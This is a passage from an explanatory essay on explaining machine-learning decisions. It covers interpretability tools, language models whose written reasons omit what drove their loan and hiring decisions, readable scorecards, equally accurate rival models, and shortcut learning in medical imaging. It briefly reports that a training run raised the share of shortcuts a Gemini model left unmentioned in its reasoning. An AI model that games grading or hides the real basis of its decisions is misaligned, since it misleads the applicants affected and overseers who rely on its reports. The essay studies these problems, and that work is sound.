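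Karvonen, Ong and colleagues then set a harder test, using behaviour that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, said in 26 of 30 attempts that a short piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the familiar names had apparently misled it.

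They collected many such cases and asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It had either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools for inspecting the network's internals, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them. One tool's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

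The researchers suggest that a planted quirk stands out because nothing in the conversation explains it, whereas the cause of ordinary behaviour is already in the text among everything else. They did not let the predictor switch units off, since that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore counts against reading internal values, but not against intervening on them. It also favours the simpler method, because the researchers found the cause of Gemma's mistake by editing the input and rerunning the model.

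### When a language model writes its own reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before it decides (a chain of thought) or explain the decision afterwards. Either text may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its decision. Karvonen and Marks describe a case in which Claude 4 Sonnet screened two job applicants whose résumés differed only in name and pronoun. It accepted one and rejected the other, giving sensible-sounding reasons each time.

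Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such cases systematically in seven models that decided on job interviews, loans and university places. A language model read some applications and proposed factors that might affect decisions. The researchers then produced two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and had the model under test decide on both. They flagged a factor if it shifted decisions significantly and was cited in the written reasoning for no more than 30 per cent of the pairs with opposite decisions.

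In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. The shifts were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. Some factors were less familiar: two models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, and one preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

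In the clearest example, the researchers added one sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped between versions, it cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4 per cent of the time.

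The reported effect and significance level imply that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. Many of these flips must therefore have had causes other than religion, such as chance, and in those cases reasoning that left out religion may have been accurate. But the net shift of about 90 approvals is too large to be chance, and nobody could have detected it by reading the reasons one at a time.

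A model's written reasoning can affect its decision and still leave out a factor that influenced the decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines which sentences in a model's reasoning lead it to reject a job applicant, such as a remark that the person is overqualified. In a statistical analysis of eight résumés, differences in which sentences appeared accounted on average for 77.5 per cent of the effect of ethnicity and gender on the decision. A model may thus reject an applicant because it has written "overqualified", while its reasoning omits that the applicant's ethnicity or gender made that remark more likely.

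Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a good grade without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

### How much written reasons help people predict

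Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best case for written reasons. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on short descriptions of people taken from tables, such as patients who might have heart disease. A second model saw one decision and had to predict the first model's decision on a similar case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

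gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 per cent. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations helped. But between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

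Some of the gain may come from explanations that any competent model could have written. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, though Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such advantage in two smaller models trained to predict their own behaviour. But the remaining gain shows that an explanation can help with prediction without containing anything specific to the model that made the decision. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues on similar grounds that reasoning that helps with prediction should count as an explanation only if it also beats plausible rival accounts.

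Researchers can also test a stated reason by acting on it. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models trivia questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. When a model's stated reason for rejecting an answer was a missing fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact. In one version of the experiment, the model switched to the rejected answer in 25 cases where an irrelevant sentence did not have this effect, and the reverse happened in 7. Two other versions showed no clear difference. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect on the answer the model had named than on one it had not mentioned, so a switch alone does not show that the stated reason was the real one.

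A refused applicant might naturally try the same test by supplying a missing document and applying again. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers, and different reasons, when someone repeats the same question. The test therefore needs many repetitions, which an applicant is unlikely to get.

### When a unit matches no human concept

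Suppose a lender's network contains a unit that is active for some night-time applicants and some daytime ones, and nobody can say what they have in common. The lender's analysts can still list the applicants who activate it, switch it off and measure how the scores change, and retrain the autoencoder to see whether the unit reappears. This could reveal something that tests of the inputs would not show, such as dozens of small interactions all passing through one internal quantity. The lender could then monitor or remove that quantity, even if nobody can say what it represents.

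The list of applicants may also show the analysts where to ask questions, for example if most of the applicants came through the same shop. But the analysts would find the answer in the shop's records, since the network contains only the pattern, not the circumstances that produced it.

Written reasons are likely to help even less with such a pattern. A language model learned to give reasons from text that people wrote, so it may well cite debt or income when the decision depended on something stranger. The method that Arcuschin and colleagues used might not expose this, because it tests only factors that another language model proposed. Designing a model around familiar concepts does not entirely remove the problem either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built with a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, but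 part of what the model represents still falls outside them.

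## Readable models and the many models that predict equally well

Every method discussed so far tries to explain an opaque model after it has been built. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions making serious decisions about people should use models they can read directly. If a scorecard predicts as well as an ensemble of 500 trees, the lender doesn't need SHAP values, because the scorecard's points are already a faithful explanation.

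### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin first argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches the model for 90 per cent of people is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation who those people are.

This applies to explanations that imitate a model, but a counterfactual can state exactly what the model would predict for one changed case without imitating it. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the lender doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant. Paying off $5,000 of debt may be harder or easier than finding a job that pays $500 more a week.

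A simple model that imitates another can also match its predictions while relying on different factors. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped explain them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the simple model could match the scores even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

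Opaque models are also easy to misuse. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1 per cent of inputs, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent for a model with three inputs. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know to consider it separately.

All this makes readable models attractive if they predict well enough. Rudin's last premise is that they usually do when the data consist of meaningful factors in a table. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a "myth". In her work on New York's electrical grid, algorithms run on the same data differed by at most 1 per cent. Reading the results led the team to correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.

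### Rule lists, additive models and fixed directions

One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules for predicting an arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

share of past cases misjudged + λ × number of rules

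With λ set at 0.01 and 10,000 past cases, an additional rule must correct at least 100 mistakes to be worth including. CORELS can prove that no other list does better by this measure, and it took less than a minute on these data.

On records from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, so 130 inputs were no better than three. But experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it, so the comparison doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning. Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending for that claim. They found little difference between standard and readable methods.

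Even a long rule-based model can allow short explanations of individual decisions. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having a recent missed payment together with a high share of accounts in arrears. To explain a refusal, the lender needs to cite only one condition the applicant met. That explanation is exact because meeting the condition is enough for refusal, whatever else is in the applicant's file.

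Additive models keep a separate curve for each factor:

score = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

Anyone can plot an additive model's curves and read off what each factor contributes. A scorecard is an additive model whose curves are flat steps, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) includes scoring systems in this family. The explainable boosting machine, a popular modern additive model, builds its curves by gradient boosting with small trees that each use a single factor.

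*Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions* (2021) describes GA²M, which extends additive models with interactions between pairs of factors. Each interaction is a two-way table or a coloured map, so a person can still inspect a few of them. Suppose the score is 1 when exactly one of two facts holds, a night-time application or an old phone. The best additive model with a separate curve for each factor predicts 0.5 for everyone, while adding one table for the pair reproduces the score perfectly. But if the score is 1 when an odd number of three facts hold, every prediction stays at 0.5 even with tables for all three pairs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by high-order interactions. Additive models are therefore weakest for the large clusters of factors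 that are hardest to explain.

A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of a factor's effect. Scorecard builders can impose one by merging neighbouring ranges until the points only rise or only fall. In a tree ensemble, the fitting algorithm rejects any split that would violate it. Nobody can follow 500 trees even with the constraint, but the lender can truthfully tell every applicant that one more late payment will never improve their score, which a SHAP value can't guarantee.

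The constraint can also hide an unexpected pattern in the data. The old residence table gave people who had just moved more points than people who had stayed for a year or two. If the builders had required that points never fall with a longer stay, fitting would have given the early bands equal points. The table would have looked sensible, and nobody would have learned why recent movers had got more points.

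### What readable models lose in accuracy

A good deal of evidence supports Rudin, though the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still says that more accurate models are generally less explainable. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a much older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models predicted just as well, and one team won a prize with an additive model.

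*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared additive models with a random forest and boosted trees on ten datasets. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, was among the best performers, level with the boosted trees. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), the largest review, covers 143 papers and 430 datasets. Neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better when there were more cases or more factors, but their advantage shrank over the years.

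In other comparisons, readable models predict less well. *XNNTab* (2025) tests models on seven datasets and scores them from 0 to 1 with a measure that gives each outcome equal weight. XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, beat the better of logistic regression and a single decision tree on all seven. The margin was 0.015 on two datasets but 0.19 on another. The paper's readable network came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven. But its readable units come from a sparse autoencoder, and such units can change from one training run to the next.

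*TabArena* (2025) uses Elo ratings to rank methods on 51 datasets. The best version of the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, scored 1292, and LightGBM, another boosting program, scored 1532. The 240-point gap means that LightGBM should beat the readable model about four times in five. Elo ratings don't measure the size of those wins, but the benchmark also reports how far each method's error exceeded that of the best method on each dataset. Those figures imply that the readable model's error was only about 7 per cent higher than LightGBM's.

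Opaque models have since improved. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1866 for a foundation model for tables. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another that scored 1676 and ranked only 11th among 99 methods. Both years' ratings set an untuned random forest at 1000, but they also depend on which other methods are included, so comparisons between years are rough. Researchers are also trying to make tabular foundation models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that takes in a table and returns the curves of an additive model.

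A lender can't easily predict which readable method will suit its data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, they found no stable ranking and no property of the data that reliably predicted the best method. Methods that search for the smallest possible model also took much longer to train.

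Rudin is therefore right that nobody should assume a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but the newer results don't justify assuming there is none. Her stronger policy proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker proposal seems a better place to start, since it would produce the figure that both sides are arguing about.

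### A language model built around named concepts

Text is a harder test than tables because single words are poor factors. Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, built their library of 33,000 concepts in order to train a readable language model, Steerling-8B. They first labelled more than a trillion word fragments of training text with these concepts. Then they inserted a module just before the model's output that splits the network's internal values *h* into three parts:

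h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

In Steerling, the known part is a weighted sum of directions, one for each named concept. The unknown part is also a weighted sum, with about three times as many concepts, which the model learns without labels. The last step is linear, so the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Steerling computes its output from these directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder's directions are estimated after the model has been trained. During training, the researchers randomly removed the remainder so that the model would learn not to rely on it.

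To measure how the module affects performance, they trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module caused a small, fixed shift in performance, with no sign that the penalty grew with scale. Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling scored 33.6 per cent on a different set of tests and five rivals averaged about 45. The rivals had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of readability from the effect of less training.

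In the final model, concepts accounted for 89 per cent of the contributions to the output. That figure includes both known and unknown concepts, so the share from the original named library must be smaller. The sum of contributions also covers only the model's last step. It shows how much an active concept such as "financial trouble" affected the output for a night-time applicant, but an ordinary network computed whether that concept was active. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

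### Readable rules that nobody can justify

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works. A readable model shows only how the model itself works. One of the oldest scoring systems in her paper, which the sociologist Ernest Burgess devised in 1928 to predict parole violations, added points to a person's risk score for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Any clerk could have added up the points, but that didn't justify either factor. The same is true of the residence points.

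Shortening a model can make its factors harder to explain. When several factors overlap, a penalty on length tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the remaining factor then carries the predictive value of all of them. A lender's model might include "lives in the east of the city" because the program dropped income and job security, which overlap with it. Readers would then look for an explanation in something about the district itself.

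Readable models help people notice predictive factors that make no theoretical sense. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that was using the word "portable" in the images, which refers to the type of X-ray machine and not to the patient's lungs. The word would have stood out immediately in a short list of rules, though someone would still have had to work out why it was there.

### Many models with the same accuracy

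In the district example, the program could perhaps have kept income instead and predicted just as well. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) traces the observation that different models can predict equally well to a 1989 textbook by McCullagh and Nelder. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman pointed out that there are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 factors from 30, and that many of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well.

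Researchers now define a Rashomon set around a reference model *f₀* that performs satisfactorily. As *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) sets it out, the set contains every model *f* of a given type for which

error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε

where ε is the extra error that the user is willing to accept. With an ε of 0.01, a model that misjudges 11 per cent of cases is as good as one that misjudges 10. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) lists ordinary decisions that can determine which of these models an institution ends up with, including the choice of dataset, factors and model type.

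Suppose a lender has two models, and each misjudges 10 of the same 100 applicants. Model A uses late payments and credit use. Model B uses income and time in the current job. If they make their mistakes about different people, the results look like this:

| Applicants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Right | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Right | Wrong |

If two models are each 90 per cent accurate on the same 100 people and share no mistakes, they disagree about 20 people. Each shared mistake reduces that number by two, so they would disagree about 10 people if they shared five mistakes and agree about everyone if they shared ten.

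One of the 20 has two late payments, a good income and ten years in the same job. Model A refuses her and Model B approves her. If the lender uses A, it can truthfully tell her that it refused her because of the late payments. Another applicant has a spotless record but has just started a low-paid job. Model A approves him and Model B refuses him, so a lender using B can truthfully give his income as the reason. Both decisions depend on which of two equally accurate models the lender chose.

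Two models can make the same decision for different reasons. Both may refuse an applicant with late payments and a low income, with one model's explanation citing the payments and the other's citing the income. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. The paper looks for it by comparing attributions, but warns that different attributions don't prove that two models work differently.

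Adding models can increase the number of applicants they disagree about. If ten models each misjudge a different 10 of 100 applicants, they will disagree about all 100. A majority vote would then be right about everyone, but real models tend to misjudge the same difficult cases, so voting helps much less in practice.

### A faithful account of an arbitrary choice

When many models predict equally well, even a perfect explanation of one of them can justify only so much. Madsen and colleagues observe that a faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of this Rashomon set, and that another training run could have produced an equally good model with a different explanation. They cite Brunet and colleagues, who found that a factor can count for someone in one model and against them in another with nearly the same accuracy. They also cite Pawelczyk and colleagues, who showed that a counterfactual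 from one model may fail under another, so a lender's advice to an applicant may stop working after the lender retrains its model.

Madsen and colleagues try to limit the problem by fixing the list of named concepts before training. Explanations of all versions of the model then use the same concepts, but two versions can still weight a concept differently.

Rudin's readable models have this problem too. She acknowledges that small changes in the data can produce a completely different decision tree, and that linear models behave the same way when factors are strongly correlated. Her main theoretical reason for expecting accurate readable models to exist is that if a very large number of models predict well, at least one of them is probably simple. But then the explanation read from that simple model is also only one of many that fit the data about equally well.

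People disagree about how much this matters morally. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites Creel and Hellman's view that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong in itself, unless the person has some other right that makes arbitrariness matter. The paper argues that arbitrariness is more worrying in medicine, where patients can hardly consent to a decision whose rationale would have changed with an equally valid model.

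The same paper found that models agree more often about the cases they are likely to get right, so institutions can use disagreement to identify cases that need review. In the example with two models, both are right about all 80 applicants they agree on, but each is right about only half of the 20 they disagree on. A lender that compared the two models could send those 20 files to a loan officer instead of issuing confident refusals with faithful explanations of the model's reasons.

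### Choosing a model that someone can defend

Rudin considers multiplicity an advantage. If many models are equally accurate, experts can require familiar factors, or require that each factor affect the prediction in a sensible direction, without losing accuracy. A lender may find that a model using late payments and credit use predicts as well as one using phone make and typing habits. It can then leave phones out instead of explaining why a certain make predicts default. Lenders and others can also search the equally accurate models for less discriminatory ones, which *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) names as a main reason for exploring Rashomon sets.

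Looking for a model with defensible factors among those that predict equally well is the most useful reply to the problem of strange factors, but it has limits. Listing every model in the set is generally impossible, so failing to find a defensible one doesn't prove that none exists. People also easily defend false patterns when they have a good story, so a lender that picks the model with the most respectable reasons may give better-sounding refusals while making just as many mistakes. The lender could also choose, from several sets of truthful reasons, the one least likely to provoke a complaint.

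Sometimes every model without the strange factor predicts worse. The lender can check this by fitting its models with and without the factor and testing both on new applicants. If leaving out the phone raises the number of mistakes from 10 to 12 per 100 applicants, the lender has to decide whether avoiding those two mistakes justifies keeping a factor it can't explain. The answer may depend on whether anyone can discover why phones predict repayment.

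## Finding out why a strange pattern holds

*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020), one of the best-known studies of phones and repayment, examined about 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that sold mainly furniture and let customers pay after delivery. The shop recorded details that almost any website can collect, such as the type of device, the email provider and the time of purchase. Given one customer who defaulted and one who paid, a model using only these details ranked the two correctly 69.6 per cent of the time. A credit bureau's score did so 68.3 per cent of the time, and a model using both the details and the score did so 73.6 per cent of the time.

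The gap in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as the gap between customers with a median bureau score and customers at the 80th percentile. An obvious explanation is that iPhone owners tend to have more money, since iPhones are expensive. Berg and colleagues cite American evidence that owning an iPhone was among the best signs of a high income. But fraudsters might also have preferred cheap phones, or the shop's advertising might have reached different people on each kind of device. The model could give the iPhone the same weight under any of these explanations, so nobody can tell which is right by studying the model.

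### What accuracy and faithfulness leave open

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a general argument of this kind about scientists who explain a model in order to learn about the world. It has five steps:

1. To test a model's accuracy, researchers compare its predictions with what happened.
2. To test an explanation's faithfulness, they compare it with the model.
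3. Neither comparison uses any information about how the world produced the outcomes.
4. A model that works as the world does and one that works differently can therefore pass both tests equally well.
5. So passing both tests does not justify a claim about how the world works.

Stricter tests of an explanation do not reveal why a strange pattern holds, because a more faithful explanation only describes the model in more detail. Oh and Jin support this with three cases of increasing difficulty.

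The easiest one to detect comes from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output, highlighted the lungs but also the image edges and the small left and right markers. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the output changed much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers happened to match the diagnosis. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The heat maps had correctly shown what affected the output, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as the lungs. Only someone who knew where the images came from and what radiologists examine could tell that the markers were irrelevant.

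In a harder case, the irrelevant factor matches the diagnosis everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie on the table in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A model that relies on position and a model that relies on disease will make identical predictions at every hospital, so testing them on more of these patients cannot tell them apart. One sick patient lying in the healthy position would distinguish the models, but researchers would have to create that case on purpose or find a ward that positions everyone alike. Either way, they need to know something about patients that is not in the model.

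The last case has no irrelevant factor. Two programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, one by adding them one at a time and the other by computing n(n + 1)/2. They always give the same answer, but a correct description of how one works would be false of the other. If some natural process added the numbers one at a time, a scientist who happened to have the first program would describe the process correctly, but only by luck, because her evidence would have supported the second program equally well.

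A modeller can try to avoid this by using only models with a realistic causal structure. Oh and Jin reply that the structure then comes from the modeller's assumptions rather than the data. Such models can still be used, but their assumptions need separate evidence.

### When prediction is enough

The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more hopeful about opaque models. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises her 2022 account, which centres on "link uncertainty", the gap between a model and the empirical evidence connecting it to the world. She thinks people can learn about the world from a model without fully understanding how it works, as long as that evidence is strong enough.

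Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which shows how individual preferences about where to live could segregate neighbourhoods. Anyone can follow the model's simple rules, but it explains the segregation of a real city only if studies of that city find that people there act on those preferences. The model's transparency does not reduce the link uncertainty. For the same reason, a readable scorecard can leave the residence points unexplained.

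Oh and Jin accept Sullivan's distinction between how something could happen and how it actually happens. They agree that a faithful explanation of an accurate model can suggest a hypothesis, provided that existing theory, other evidence or a feasible test gives scientists a reason to take it seriously. They also point out that few scientists would publish a claim about a mechanism based on an attribution alone. They are therefore mainly warning people who treat an attribution as a discovery, rather than criticizing careful researchers.

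Reliabilists such as Juan Durán would reply that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if no one understands that process. Oh and Jin agree about prediction. If a model has a good record, a lender who doesn't know why phones matter may still believe its estimate that an applicant will repay.

This concession covers most of a lender's daily work. But as with the residence points, the reason for the pattern matters once conditions change. If iPhones predict repayment because they are expensive, the pattern should weaken as cheap second-hand iPhones become common.

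### Four origins and how to test for them

Oh and Jin leave open what kind of outside evidence would be enough. That depends on what might have produced the pattern. A pattern that makes no sense could come from chance, from how someone collected the data (a shortcut), from another factor that it stands in for (a proxy), or from a real cause that nobody has understood yet.

| Origin | How it could link iPhones to repayment | Test | Result if this is the origin |
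|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The iPhone users in the sample happened to repay | Check new customers of the same shop | The link disappears |
| Shortcut | The shop's fraud filter worked only on its iPhone app | Check another shop, or remove the suspected source | The link disappears or weakens |
| Proxy | iPhone users have higher incomes | Compare customers with the same income | The link disappears within each income group |
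| Real cause not yet understood | Something about using the phone, such as its reminders, makes people pay on time | Change that thing for randomly chosen customers | Their repayment changes |

To illustrate the proxy test with invented numbers, suppose 1 per cent of customers with high incomes default and 4 per cent of those with low incomes do, whatever phone they use. Among 1,000 iPhone users, 800 have high incomes and 200 have low ones, which gives 8 + 8 = 16 defaults. Among 1,000 Android users, 300 have high incomes and 700 have low ones, which gives 3 + 28 = 31 defaults. Android users default almost twice as often overall, but the phone makes no difference among customers with similar incomes.

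The gap often shrinks without disappearing. The rest may come from another proxy, such as savings, or from errors in the recorded incomes. The test also works only for explanations that someone has thought of and has data on.

The other tests have gaps too. A proxy for income will probably pass both a test on new customers and a test at a different shop. A shortcut will also pass the test at a different shop if both shops collect their data in the same way, as with the patients' positions. The categories can also overlap, since a scanner's settings may act as a proxy for the hospital that used it. Passing one test rules out only one of the four possible origins.

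What an experiment can show also depends on what the researchers change. DeGrave and colleagues learned what the network used by swapping the markers on X-rays. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, a program that adds one disease to a clear chest X-ray. Existing diagnostic models then often raised their estimates for other diseases too. Editing a model's inputs in this way shows what the model does. To find out whether phones affect repayment, a lender would have to change something about its customers' phones rather than the phone field in the model.

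### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues showed how convincing a meaningless prediction can look. They trained a standard image network on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the network ranked 63 per cent of pairs of patients correctly for beans and 73 per cent for beer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 critique of how people talk about AI, calls the network's heat maps spurious.

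A model could predict from knee X-rays whether people ate beans or drank beer, though nobody believes that beans leave a mark on the knee. Dartmouth Health's own account, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, presents this as a case of shortcut learning. A related study by the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), suggests one way the shortcut might work. It found that a network could identify with more than 95 per cent accuracy which clinic had taken a knee X-ray.

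Suppose two clinics are the same size, and 60 per cent of patients drink beer at one but only 30 per cent at the other. A model that detects only which clinic a patient attends will rank a beer drinker above a non-drinker about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. It would do just as well on new patients from the same two clinics, so a test on held-back cases would not reveal that it relies on the clinic. Training and testing within a single clinic would prevent this, though the model might still use signs of age or sex.

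The bean example is useful because the prediction is so absurd that people look for the error. If the same network had predicted knee pain, the clinic could have contributed just as much to the prediction, and the result would have seemed reasonable. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, lists cases in which the target was a real medical condition. In one, models meant to detect a collapsed lung relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. In another, the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly.

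### Race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks could tell patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. They used three collections of chest X-rays, each with between 53,000 and 91,000 patients. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another still ranked 96 to 98 per cent of pairs of patients correctly, which rules out chance and anything peculiar to one hospital.

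The researchers then tested possible sources one at a time.

| Suspected source | What they did | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predicted race from this alone | 52–55% |
| Disease | Predicted race from the diagnoses alone | 57–61% |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Predicted race from these records without the image | 64–65% |
| Dense bone | Removed the brightest parts of the image | 94–96% |

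None of these came close to explaining the result. In most cases, networks predicted almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Even when images were reduced to four by four pixels, the predictions were better than chance.

Gichoya and colleagues state in their summary that the networks do not rely on proxies, but later allow that a combination of factors could be partly responsible. The later statement fits the evidence better. A factor that predicts little by itself can still matter when combined with others, and their test of combined factors included only those in the records. Body mass index, for example, does not show where the fat is. They also report that the figure fell to 75 per cent for a network trained on data with diseases evenly distributed.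 This may mean that disease contributed something, or that this network had less data to learn from.

Later studies have found some of the sources. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, asked whether the information lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the number of pixels of each shade was enough to predict race, without any information about where the pixels were. It also cites a 2024 study by William Lotter, which found that technical settings, such as the angle from which the X-ray was taken, were major contributors. Gichoya and colleagues had presumed that two of their hospitals imaged everyone the same way regardless of race. If hospitals in general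 image patients of different races differently, testing a network at another hospital will not reveal the difference.

Heart ultrasound shows more clearly how a proxy can work. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that networks recognised sex and age well from ultrasound videos but race much less well. They then changed the mix of patients in the training data, in one version making 80 per cent of the White patients men and 80 per cent of the others women. Given one White patient and one other patient from that mix, a model that recognised sex perfectly but had no other information about race would correctly pick out the White patient 80 per cent of the time.

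Varying the mix of sex or age in this way moved the networks' results for race from 53 to 85 per cent. Changing the racial mix had little effect on predictions of sex or age. Duffy and colleagues conclude that much of the networks' apparent ability to recognise race could come from recognising other differences between the groups. They do not claim to explain the X-ray results, which no known proxy fully accounts for.

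Removing part of an image can show where the predictive information is. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, studied heart scans of 218 Black and 218 White people matched for age and sex, all taken on one type of scanner. A network identified race correctly in 95.9 per cent of cases. When the researchers cropped the scans tightly around the heart, accuracy fell to 55.4 per cent, close to guessing. When they blurred the heart and kept everything else, accuracy was still 91.3 per cent.

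The heat maps pointed to fat under the skin and to distortions from scanning. The Black participants also had a higher average body mass index, 28.6 compared with 26.9. These findings are only leads, because knowing that the information lies outside the heart does not explain why it is there.

A diagnostic model that could recognise race may not use it. To examine this, Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze them, and tested how well race could be predicted from their internal values. On the hospital's own patients, the predictions were correct for only 64 per cent of pairs. They also cite Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that diagnostic training added little of it.

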